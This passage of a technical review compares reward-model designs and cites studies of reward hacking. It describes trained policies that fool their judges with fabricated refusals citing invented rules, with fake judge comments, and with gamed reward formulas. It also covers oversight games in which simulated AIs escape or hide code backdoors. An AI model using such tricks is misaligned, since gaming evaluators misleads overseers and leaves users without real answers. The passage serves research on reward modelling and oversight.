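| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
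| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

In the first row, the reward models differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. PPO seems to need a reward model that is accurate enough, but extra accuracy beyond that point did not measurably improve the policies. These policies also scored about the same as one that the Tulu developers had trained on similar comparisons with direct preference optimization, so the comparisons may have limited how well the policies could score.

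The reward models in the second row had the right starting weights but were not trained on comparisons from the policy's prompts. They scored better on RewardBench 2 than most of those in the first row but produced worse policies. This problem looks easy to fix, because adding the Tulu comparisons to the Skywork ones brought the policy back up to about 60.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among 16 answers, but the policies they trained gained only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 in the first row. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

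This supports Meta's advice but not the reason Meta gave for it. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, so the reward models built on them had the same knowledge from pretraining but differed in their later fine-tuning. The two kinds were about equally good at detecting factual errors. After training on the Tulu data, the Llama-based reward models scored 75.4 on that part of the benchmark, and the Tulu-based ones scored 74.3. A lack of factual knowledge therefore probably didn't cause the problems in the Llama-based runs.

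The best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models could identify good answers from the untrained policy. But picking from 16 answers is much milder optimization than PPO, and these reward models may become unreliable once the policy's answers start to change. The value model might also contribute. If it starts from the reward model's weights, as InstructGPT's did, a mismatch might harm its predictions too. The problem could then be smaller under GRPO, which has no value model, but Malik and colleagues did not run GRPO, so this is a guess.

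Experiments by Dou and colleagues suggest that a reward model doesn't always need to share a lineage with the policy it improves. Skywork's 8B reward model, which descends from Llama 3.1, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 1.9 points and the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 2.1. POLAR-7B started from an InternLM model, yet it raised the Llama policy by 9.0 points, its largest gain on any of the four policies. The two InternLM2 reward models, however, show some benefit from shared lineage, since they helped the InternLM policy more than any other policy.

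The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Dou and colleagues tested published conventional reward models that weren't built for the policies they trained, and the gains ranged from slightly below zero to 4.0 points. Malik and colleagues got similarly small gains from mismatched reward models and found larger ones only when both the starting weights and the prompts matched. The policies and benchmarks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer who sees a modest gain from a downloaded reward model might see a larger one from a matched model.

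### Shared blind spots and self-preference

A reward model that starts from the same weights as the policy has the same drawback as a policy that judges itself. It inherits the policy's mistakes along with its knowledge, so it may approve a factual error such as a wrong opening date for a bridge.

Malik and colleagues found signs that reward models inherit strengths and weaknesses from the models they start from. Their reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6 on mathematics, higher than the 70B Llama-based one at 69.9. The Tulu-based 8B models trained on the same data scored 57.9 to 62.8. Qwen's chat models are also strong at mathematics, so the skill appears to carry over. Safety scores dropped when the reward model started from a later stage of Tulu's post-training, which is also in line with the chat models. A reward model built on a Tulu policy that is weak at mathematics would therefore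 give its least reliable feedback where the policy most needs correction.

Reward models also tend to favour text from their own model family. Earlier work had reported this for language models used as judges, and Malik and colleagues checked it for scalar reward models. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them using reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Because some language models write better answers than others, they compared the rankings between groups of reward models. Each group ranked answers from its own family higher than the other groups did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when they compared only reward models trained on the same data.

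During reinforcement learning, this bias may do less damage than expected. All the answers in a training step come from the same policy, so if the reward model adds half a point to each, subtracting the average score removes the bonus. The bias can affect training only if it favours some of the policy's answers over others, such as those in the policy's most typical style. The policy would then use that style more often, and a benchmark average might not reveal the change. A uniform bonus does matter when the reward model is used to compare answers from different models, for example to choose between two finished policies.

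A developer can start the reward model from the policy's lineage and still use another model's judgement by training on its labels. The reward models that worked best in the PPO experiments started from Tulu weights, but GPT-4o labelled most of their comparisons. A label from a stronger model can correct a mistake that the reward model and the policy share, provided that the stronger model doesn't make the same mistake and the training data includes enough cases like it. This also takes little compute during the run, because the large model labels the comparisons once, in advance, and only the small reward model scores the policy's answers.

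## More parameters or more reasoning per judgement

A developer who has settled on a base model and a set of comparisons can still choose how much compute goes into each judgement. Instead of using a larger reward model, they can have a small judge write out its reasoning first, sample several verdicts from it, or combine the scores of several small reward models. The table shows what each option provides for the same 28 trillion operations. (This is arithmetic from the earlier operation counts, for an answer of 1,000 tokens.)

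| Option | What 28 trillion operations provide |
|---|---|
| A larger model | A 14B model reads the answer once |
| Written reasoning | A 4B judge reads the answer and writes 2,500 tokens about it |
| Several verdicts | A 4B judge reads the answer once and writes five verdicts of 500 tokens each |
| Several models | Seven 2B models each read the answer once |

The 4B judge takes up 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with 28 for either the 14B model or the seven 2B models together. But its 2,500 tokens of reasoning require 2,500 sequential passes, while five shorter verdicts generated in parallel require only 500.

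### A 4B thinking judge against a 14B answer-only judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning makes a judge better at training policies. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to a broad mix of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

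The answer-only judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output the score directly. The thinking judges had up to 8 billion and first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning and scores, a form of distillation. A round of GRPO then mainly stopped them from producing malformed output.

The researchers used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. Policies trained with larger answer-only judges reached higher peak gold scores and declined later, much as in the earlier studies of size. But even with the 14B judge, the policies ended up scoring nearly perfectly with their own judge and poorly with the gold evaluator. Adding a KL penalty to the 14B runs did not prevent this at any of the four weights tested.

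Under the 4B and 8B thinking judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. An 8B Llama policy therefore finished with a far higher gold score under a 4B thinking judge than under a 14B answer-only judge. The 1.7B thinking judge was too weak to prevent gold scores from falling, though they fell less than under the 1.7B answer-only judge.

Agreement with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of answers did not predict these results. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

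| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B answer-only, with rubrics written by the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Fall |
| 4B thinking, distilled | 85.9 | Rise |
| 8B thinking, distilled | 89.3 | Rise |
| 4B thinking, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fall |
| 8B thinking, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fall |

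The 14B answer-only judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the distilled 4B thinking judge did, but the policies trained with it still collapsed. Giving it rubrics raised its agreement above that of every thinking judge but didn't prevent the collapse.

The length of the reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained two more 8B judges on shorter reasoning from the gold evaluator. The low-effort judge averaged 43 tokens per verdict and reached an agreement of 79.9, and the policies trained with it exploited it badly. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge, which wrote 200 tokens, were better, and those trained with the original high-effort judge, which wrote 982 tokens, were the best.

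If the 4B thinking judge also writes about 1,000 tokens, it needs 16 trillion operations to judge a 1,000-token answer, while the 14B answer-only judge needs 28 trillion. Liu and colleagues ran the thinking judges on four of their eight GPU nodes, or 32 of 64 chips. By operation counts, a 4B judge would account for only about a fifth of the work of training an 8B policy. The gap is probably because models write more slowly than they read, although the split shows only how much hardware the researchers set aside, not how busy it was.

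They also tried 8B judges that compare answers in pairs. The thinking judge again led to much higher gold scores than the answer-only one, but training took about six times as long as with a judge that scores answers one at a time.

### What the winning policy had learned

The high gold scores came from a trick. In one example from step 1,100, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy trained by the 4B thinking judge outputs a refusal saying that "platform policy" forbids it to write text. The output then includes a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that bans exactly this request. The gold evaluator's reasoning treats the invented rule as real, and the evaluator scores the answer 9 out of 9.

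Liu and colleagues checked 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The prompt for the judge, gpt-oss-120b, already included a warning about answers crafted to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the Llama policy won 89.6 per cent of comparisons, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4). On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it won only 39.1 per cent. The Llama policy trained by the pairwise thinking judge won 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder prompts. Its answers included new requirements, which they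 met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

So the gold scores don't show that the thinking judge trained a better policy, because anyone who wanted the essay would prefer almost any honest attempt to what this policy wrote. They show that the policies trained under answer-only judges exploited errors that the gold evaluator did not share, while this policy exploited errors that both the thinking judge and the gold evaluator made. A judge trained to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, which would explain why the trick worked on both, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Some of the slower gains before step 700 may have been real, but it would take human raters to find out.

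A developer would have found the problem with this run by reading ten of the policy's answers. It would not have been visible in the scores, because the training reward and the gold score rose together, and a public benchmark would also have shown an improvement.

### The opposite ranking in story writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found the reverse in its story-writing experiments. Raychev and colleagues trained policies in eight combinations of policy size and judge size, once with a thinking judge and once with an answer-only judge. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. But the policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of the eight combinations.

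| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge's lead at the peak (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, enough to win about 67 per cent of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals come from resampling the evaluator's verdicts, so they don't cover how much the results might vary between training runs. The policies trained by thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies.

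An experiment with partly trained judges suggests that accuracy is an even worse guide. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a 4B thinking judge at intervals during its training and used each copy to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7 per cent at the start to 79.2 per cent at step 250 and 82.3 per cent at step 300, but the step-250 judge trained a better policy than the step-300 one. Each policy was trained only once, so a difference between neighbouring copies could be due to chance.

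How far the main result extends beyond this gold evaluator is doubtful. In a follow-up, a much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the best snapshots of the 4B policies. It preferred the answer-only side in 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive. It looks somewhat worse than that for the 4B judges, because a 135-point lead implies winning about 69 per cent of comparisons, and the 95 per cent interval around 17 out of 40 only reaches 58. The second evaluator apparently did not see most of the advantage that the first one measured. (It saw each pair in one order only, so it isn't a very reliable check either.)

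### Why the studies might disagree

The two studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General user requests | Short stories |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | A 32B Qwen3 trained on Reddit votes, which does not |
| Training of thinking judges | Imitating the gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
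| Judge's output | Mostly a score for one answer | A choice between two answers |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |

Distillation is the best-supported explanation. When Liu and colleagues skipped it and trained thinking judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies exploited those judges much as they exploited answer-only ones. Skipping distillation lowered the 4B judge's agreement with the gold evaluator by less than a point. The lack of distillation would explain why the thinking judges had no lasting advantage in the story experiments, but not why they did worse than answer-only judges.

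Raychev and colleagues tried distillation on one 4B judge, which reached 64.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 per cent with GRPO. The distilled judge imitated the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B model because their gold evaluator writes no reasoning to imitate. The result is therefore weak evidence about copying the gold evaluator itself.

The judge's output format is probably not the cause, since Liu and colleagues got the same ranking with pairwise judges. The task, the policy-training algorithm and the length of training remain untested as causes. Under thinking judges, gold score rose fastest after step 700, with larger batches than Raychev and colleagues used, so training of the story policies may have ended long before they could learn a comparable trick.

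The type of gold evaluator could matter a great deal. In both studies, the winning judges worked the same way as the gold evaluator, reasoning first in one study and giving only an answer in the other. As one possible explanation, Raychev and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned judge may fall back on the preferences of the model it came from when it sees unfamiliar text, and that answer-only judges may share more of those preferences with an answer-only gold evaluator. They propose comparing their gold evaluator with the same model before fine-tuning, but have not done so. A more direct test would be to repeat either study with the other kind of gold evaluator, which neither team did.

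They also suggest that GRPO may teach a judge reasoning that fits its training stories but fails on new ones, because it rewards only the final verdict. This is untested too. Nobody has shown that written reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit on open-ended tasks, so a developer who uses it should check that it improves the policy's answers. Neither study covers the different task of checking a mathematical solution step by step, as Ding and colleagues' judge does.

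### Several verdicts from one judge

Combining several sampled verdicts cancels some of their random error. If a judge picks the better answer 70 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five verdicts is right about 84 per cent of the time. But the mistakes are not independent, because the verdicts come from the same network reading the same answer. If the judge always misjudges fabricated refusals, a majority of 32 verdicts will still be wrong.

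Zijun Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, measured how far repeated sampling can substitute for a larger judge. For each prompt, their 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles for what a good answer needs, critiques the candidate answers, and scores each from 1 to 10. The method then adds up the scores from several samples, which also makes ties less likely. In a refined version, a second 27B model rates the verdicts, and only the better half count. The table shows average scores across several reward-model benchmarks.

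| Verdicts per judgement | Simple sum | With the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no random sampling | 69.9 | – |
| 1, sampled | 67.9 | – |
| 8, sampled | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32, sampled | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Sampling 32 verdicts instead of 1 adds 3.1 points, but most of that gain only makes up for the randomness of sampling. Compared with a single verdict produced without random sampling, 32 verdicts add 1.1 points. The second model is a better use of compute, since 8 verdicts with it beat 32 without it.

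The researchers also trained larger judges with the same method, including one built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. On RewardBench, summing 32 verdicts from the 27B judge gave about the same accuracy as one verdict from the 671B judge, and using 8 verdicts from the 27B judge with the second model did better. DeepSeek-V3 has only about 37 billion active parameters, so 32 verdicts from the 27B judge take about 23 times as many operations as one verdict of the same length from the larger judge. But the 27B judge needs far less memory, 54 gigabytes against about 1.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Repeated sampling therefore suits a developer who has spare compute but too little memory for a very large model.

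Longer reasoning did not help here. On a sample of 300 test items, DeepSeek-R1, a model known for long reasoning, scored below a 236B judge that had completed only fine-tuning, the first stage of the training. On benchmark items with checkable answers, a scalar reward model with the same 27B base as DeepSeek-GRM and compatible training data scored 66.7, while DeepSeek-GRM's best result with 32 verdicts was 63.2.

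These are all benchmark scores, which have predicted policy quality poorly throughout this comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues list using the judge in reinforcement learning as future work. Raychev and colleagues found only modest accuracy gains from voting over 5 or 16 verdicts and used a single verdict per ordering to train their policies.

Using a judge's own probabilities gives finer scores with less computation, because it takes one verdict instead of many. In the experiments with gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the reward is 7.4. However, this method can't correct a line of reasoning that has already gone wrong.

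### Several small reward models

In 2023, researchers hoped that a group of small reward models, called an ensemble, could resist exploitation without the cost of a large one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons, changing only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the output layer. They combined the five scores in different ways:

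- mean: the average score
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

Suppose the five models give a bad answer scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0, and a better answer about 0.9 each. The bad answer's mean is 1.0, so averaging ranks it first because of one faulty model. Its worst-case score is 0.4 and its uncertainty-weighted score, with λ at 0.5, is about 0.5, so both of these methods rank the better answer first.

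Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used a 7B model as the gold evaluator. In best-of-n, the ensembles' worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped. Under PPO, these scores reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt the policy. The ensemble still helped when each member was about as large as the 1.4B policy, so its benefit added to that of size. Four or five members were enough.

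They argued that an ensemble takes less compute to train than a larger reward model, because a larger model requires more pretraining, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning the same base model several times. That argument is weaker now that developers can download strong open models in many sizes. Running five models also takes as much compute as running one that is five times as large.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members share the same pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

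All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they differed when outputs were optimized against them. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, even at larger sizes. In one best-of-n test on summaries, those chosen by a single 3B reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining. The second ensemble is more robust, but having to pretrain every member removes its cost advantage.

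Pretraining the ensemble members separately still left some errors. When a policy was trained against an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Training against an ensemble for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, and training against one for factual accuracy made them short and removed numbers. All the members rewarded these habits, so their scores showed no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble shows uncertainty well on close calls but not on answers far from its training data, where the members may all be wrong in the same way.

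They also note that later work reduced the resources ensembles need, by using small adapters or averaging the members' weights, but only when the members share the same pretraining. Starting the members from open models of different families might give more variety while using few resources, though neither of these studies tried it.

Liu and colleagues list an ensemble of judges as one possible defence against the tricks their policies learned, but their results show that its members would be hard to choose. The fabricated refusals got high scores from a 4B Qwen3 judge and from gpt-oss-120b, and did well with GPT-4.1 on creative writing, so an ensemble of those three would probably have given them high scores too. The Qwen3 judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

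## Whether a weaker reward model can train a stronger policy

An 8B policy learned to fool a 120B evaluator, so size alone does not protect a reward model. But developers of the strongest models often have no stronger model to use as a judge, so they need to know whether a reward model that is worse than the policy at a task can still make the policy better at it.

Wang describes two accounts of what makes exploitation of a reward model worse. According to the gap account, it depends on the difference in capability between the reward model and the policy, so a reward model that works for one policy may fail for a better one. According to the judge account, it depends on the reward model's own accuracy, and a strong policy exploits a given reward model about as badly as a weak one does. If the gap account is right, a developer has to keep improving the reward model along with the policy, whereas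 under the judge account the developer can stop once the reward model is accurate enough and spend the rest of the budget on the policy.

### One formula for both accounts

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game in which a Guard tries to catch bad behaviour and a Houdini tries to get it past the Guard. Each player has an Elo rating, and the Guard's chance of winning depends on the two ratings, E_G and E_H:

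P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

They assume that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general ability, and goes flat again once more ability makes no difference. (Their measure of general ability is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena.) On the rising part:

E_G = a + m_G × g and E_H = b + m_H × h

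Here g and h are the general abilities of the Guard and the Houdini, and the slopes m_G and m_H measure how much ability helps in each role.

If both slopes are 1, only the gap between g and h matters, as in the gap account, so adding 100 points to both models' ability changes nothing. If m_H is zero, a more capable Houdini is no harder to catch, so only the Guard's ability matters, as in the judge account. Engels and colleagues do not discuss this dispute, but under their formula, which account holds depends on the two slopes, which may differ from task to task.

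They did differ in the four games that the researchers had language models play:

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of ability on the Guard | Effect of ability on the Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps | None |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Helps | Almost none |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Helps more than it helps the Houdini | Helps |
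| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Helps slightly | Helps a lot |

Debate and Wargames fit the judge account. Backdoor Code looks worst for the overseer, but the reason is less alarming than the slopes imply. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from more capable models were no more likely to get past the Guard.

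Engels and colleagues also estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points of general ability if intermediate models could each oversee the next stronger one. The estimates range from 9.4 per cent in Wargames to 51.7 per cent in Debate, so success at the same gap depends heavily on the task. But none of these models trained against its overseer. Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for exploiting whatever its overseer misses, so a policy in training could be much harder to oversee than these Houdinis.

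### Why a reward model might need to be stronger

Suppose a developer trains a policy to write original poems, and the policy sometimes reproduces one from an obscure book that was not in the reward model's training data. The reward model gives the copied poem a high score, so training makes copying more likely. Occasional copying is enough for this to happen, even without any planned deception. The more information a policy has that its reward model lacks, the more opportunities there are for this kind of error.

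A stronger reward model would know more books but would probably still have gaps. *Informed oversight*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, argues that overseeing an agent can be hard even for a smarter overseer. It requires the overseer's reward to be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent. Roughly, the reward may contain errors as long as the agent cannot predict them. A brilliant critic fails this condition if a mediocre writer plagiarizes a book the critic has not read.

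The critic lacks information about where the poem came from. A developer could supply some of it by showing the reward model the policy's reasoning or the results of a text search. But visible reasoning could also influence the judge, so *SIGMA* hides it.

### Why a weaker one might be enough

If most tasks are easier to check than to solve, a reward model can be much worse than the policy at producing answers and still score them correctly. For example, factoring 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) gives this difference in difficulty as one reason why a separate model for checking solutions should work. A textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says that oversight is viable only if verification is easier than generation.

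Some tasks don't meet that condition. For example, if a model wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, people could not reliably tell whether the code followed the user's intentions or was safe to run (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*).

The multiplication example is also unusually favourable because the check is conclusive no matter who proposed the numbers. A reward model that scores an essay can rely only on signs of quality, which a policy can learn to fake. The mistakes in a typical wrong answer might be easy to spot, but the few wrong answers that look best might still be hard to reject, and reinforcement learning selects those.

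Even in mathematics, answers are not always easy to check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a judge whether the final answer to a problem was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Finding a flaw in the solution doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

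### Small verifiers for large generators

Cobbe and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on GSM8K as generators, had each one write 100 solutions to every training problem, and labelled the solutions right or wrong by their final answers. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one, which is best-of-n with a learned reward model. With the full training set, adding a verifier helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

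Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They suggest that the verifier may rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to separate good solutions from bad ones.

That explanation makes the result less reassuring for reinforcement learning. Coarse heuristics are enough to rank solutions from a fixed generator, but a policy in training would learn to satisfy them. There was a hint of this even in best-of-n, where accuracy with a 6B verifier rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The researchers attribute the fall to solutions that fool the verifier.

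Results have not always favoured a large generator either. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) trained much smaller models on the same kind of problem and used a verifier to pick the best of 48 solutions. With a 125M-parameter generator, replacing a 125M verifier with a 1.3B one raised accuracy by 7.2 points, from 68.9 to 76.1 per cent. Also replacing the generator with a 1.3B one added 5.4 points, bringing accuracy to 81.5 per cent. The training data probably explains the difference from the earlier result. These generators had learned from 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions written by GPT-3.5, and even the smallest solved 63 per cent of test problems on its own, which left less room for a larger one to improve accuracy.

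Both studies used known answers to train the verifier. This training, on thousands of similar problems, is part of why a small verifier can identify which of 100 solutions is correct.

### More capable agents under a fixed reward

The clearest support for the gap account comes from outside language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed reward formulas in four simulations (traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and measured how each agent scored on the true objective. They made agents more capable mainly by making their networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

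In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more of the flawed reward but did worse on the true objective. In four of those five, the true score dropped suddenly once the agents reached a certain size. In one traffic case, the reward was the average speed of all cars, but the real goal was short journeys. Smaller agents learned to merge a car onto the highway with little disruption, while larger ones kept the average speed high by stopping the car on the ramp.

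An invented example shows why that increases the reward. Suppose ten cars drive at 30 metres per second when nobody merges, and slow to 25 when an eleventh car joins them. The average speed is 25 if the eleventh car joins, but 300 / 11, or about 27.3, if it waits forever, even though its passengers then never reach their destination.

The formula was equally inaccurate for small and large agents, so the judge account alone cannot explain why only the large ones exploited it. The trick was probably hard to find, which would mean that an agent's capability matters most when an exploit takes skill to discover or carry out. Language-model policies often don't need to discover an exploit, because they already write fluent wrong answers before training and the reward model accepts some of them. That may be why Gao and colleagues found that a 6B policy exploited a reward model no more than a 1.2B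 policy did. There could also be a capability threshold that small policies have not reached.

### Weak labels for a strong model

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied weak supervision more directly. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

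PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a weak model at 60 per cent, a student at 62 per cent and a ceiling of 80 per cent, the PGR is 10 per cent.

Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always outperformed the weaker model. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Adding a loss term that reinforced the strong model's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The strong model had apparently learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicated which task to do.

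Students did much worse at reward modelling. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. Passing the labels through a chain of intermediate models did not help. Even a large reward model therefore ends up only slightly better than the weak model that labelled its training comparisons.

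A wider gap between supervisor and student had mixed effects. When the gap was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it picked up the supervisor's errors. With small gaps, accuracy usually kept rising. But in reward modelling, the share of the gap recovered stayed roughly constant or increased as the gap widened, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

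*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for a student to beat its supervisor. For regression, it proves that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is how far the trained student still differs from the supervisor's labels. If the labels have an average error of 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student improves because it fails to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes.

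Neither paper studies reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own training examples. If the reward model overrates an answer, the policy produces that answer more often at the next step, which gives the mistake more influence on training. In supervised training, the student doesn't choose the examples, so a supervisor's mistakes appear only as often as those examples elicit them. Failing to fit the training signal can also help a supervised student by keeping it from learning wrong labels, but in reinforcement learning it only means that the policy is training slowly.

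### A weaker judge in a full training run

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the experiment closest to current practice. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model after supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout. The task was mathematics at about the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge saw the problem and the policy's visible solution but no reference answer. It evaluated each solution eight times, and the reward was the fraction of times it accepted the solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, except in one comparison run, which trained on it directly.

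The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and overtook the judge early in training.

| Reward | Policy's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flash Lite judge | 72.6% |
| Flash Lite judge, with a critic arguing against the solution | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

A judge that solved two thirds of the problems therefore trained a policy to solve almost three quarters. The policy started below 66.7 per cent, so training with the judge produced at least 56 per cent of the improvement that training with the answer key did.

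As training continued, accuracy fell from its peak and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. The reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop training. The policy had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. About 90 per cent of its solutions did this by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

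In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. The judge was still the same Flash Lite model, so the change reduced its compute per judgement, not its size.

Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their results are consistent with that but do not establish it, because weakening the judge both widens its gap with the policy and lowers its accuracy, and either change could speed up exploitation. Separating the two explanations would require varying the policy as well.

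Adding a critic, as in the middle row of the table, may be an alternative to using a larger judge. The policy also acts as the critic, which reads a solution, argues that it is wrong, and earns reward when the judge agrees. This is a form of debate, which researchers proposed in 2018 for overseeing models stronger than their judges. Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the plain judge and the answer key, and accuracy held up for many more training steps. With the weakened judge, letting the solver write a rebuttal raised accuracy nearly to the level of the standard judge with a critic.

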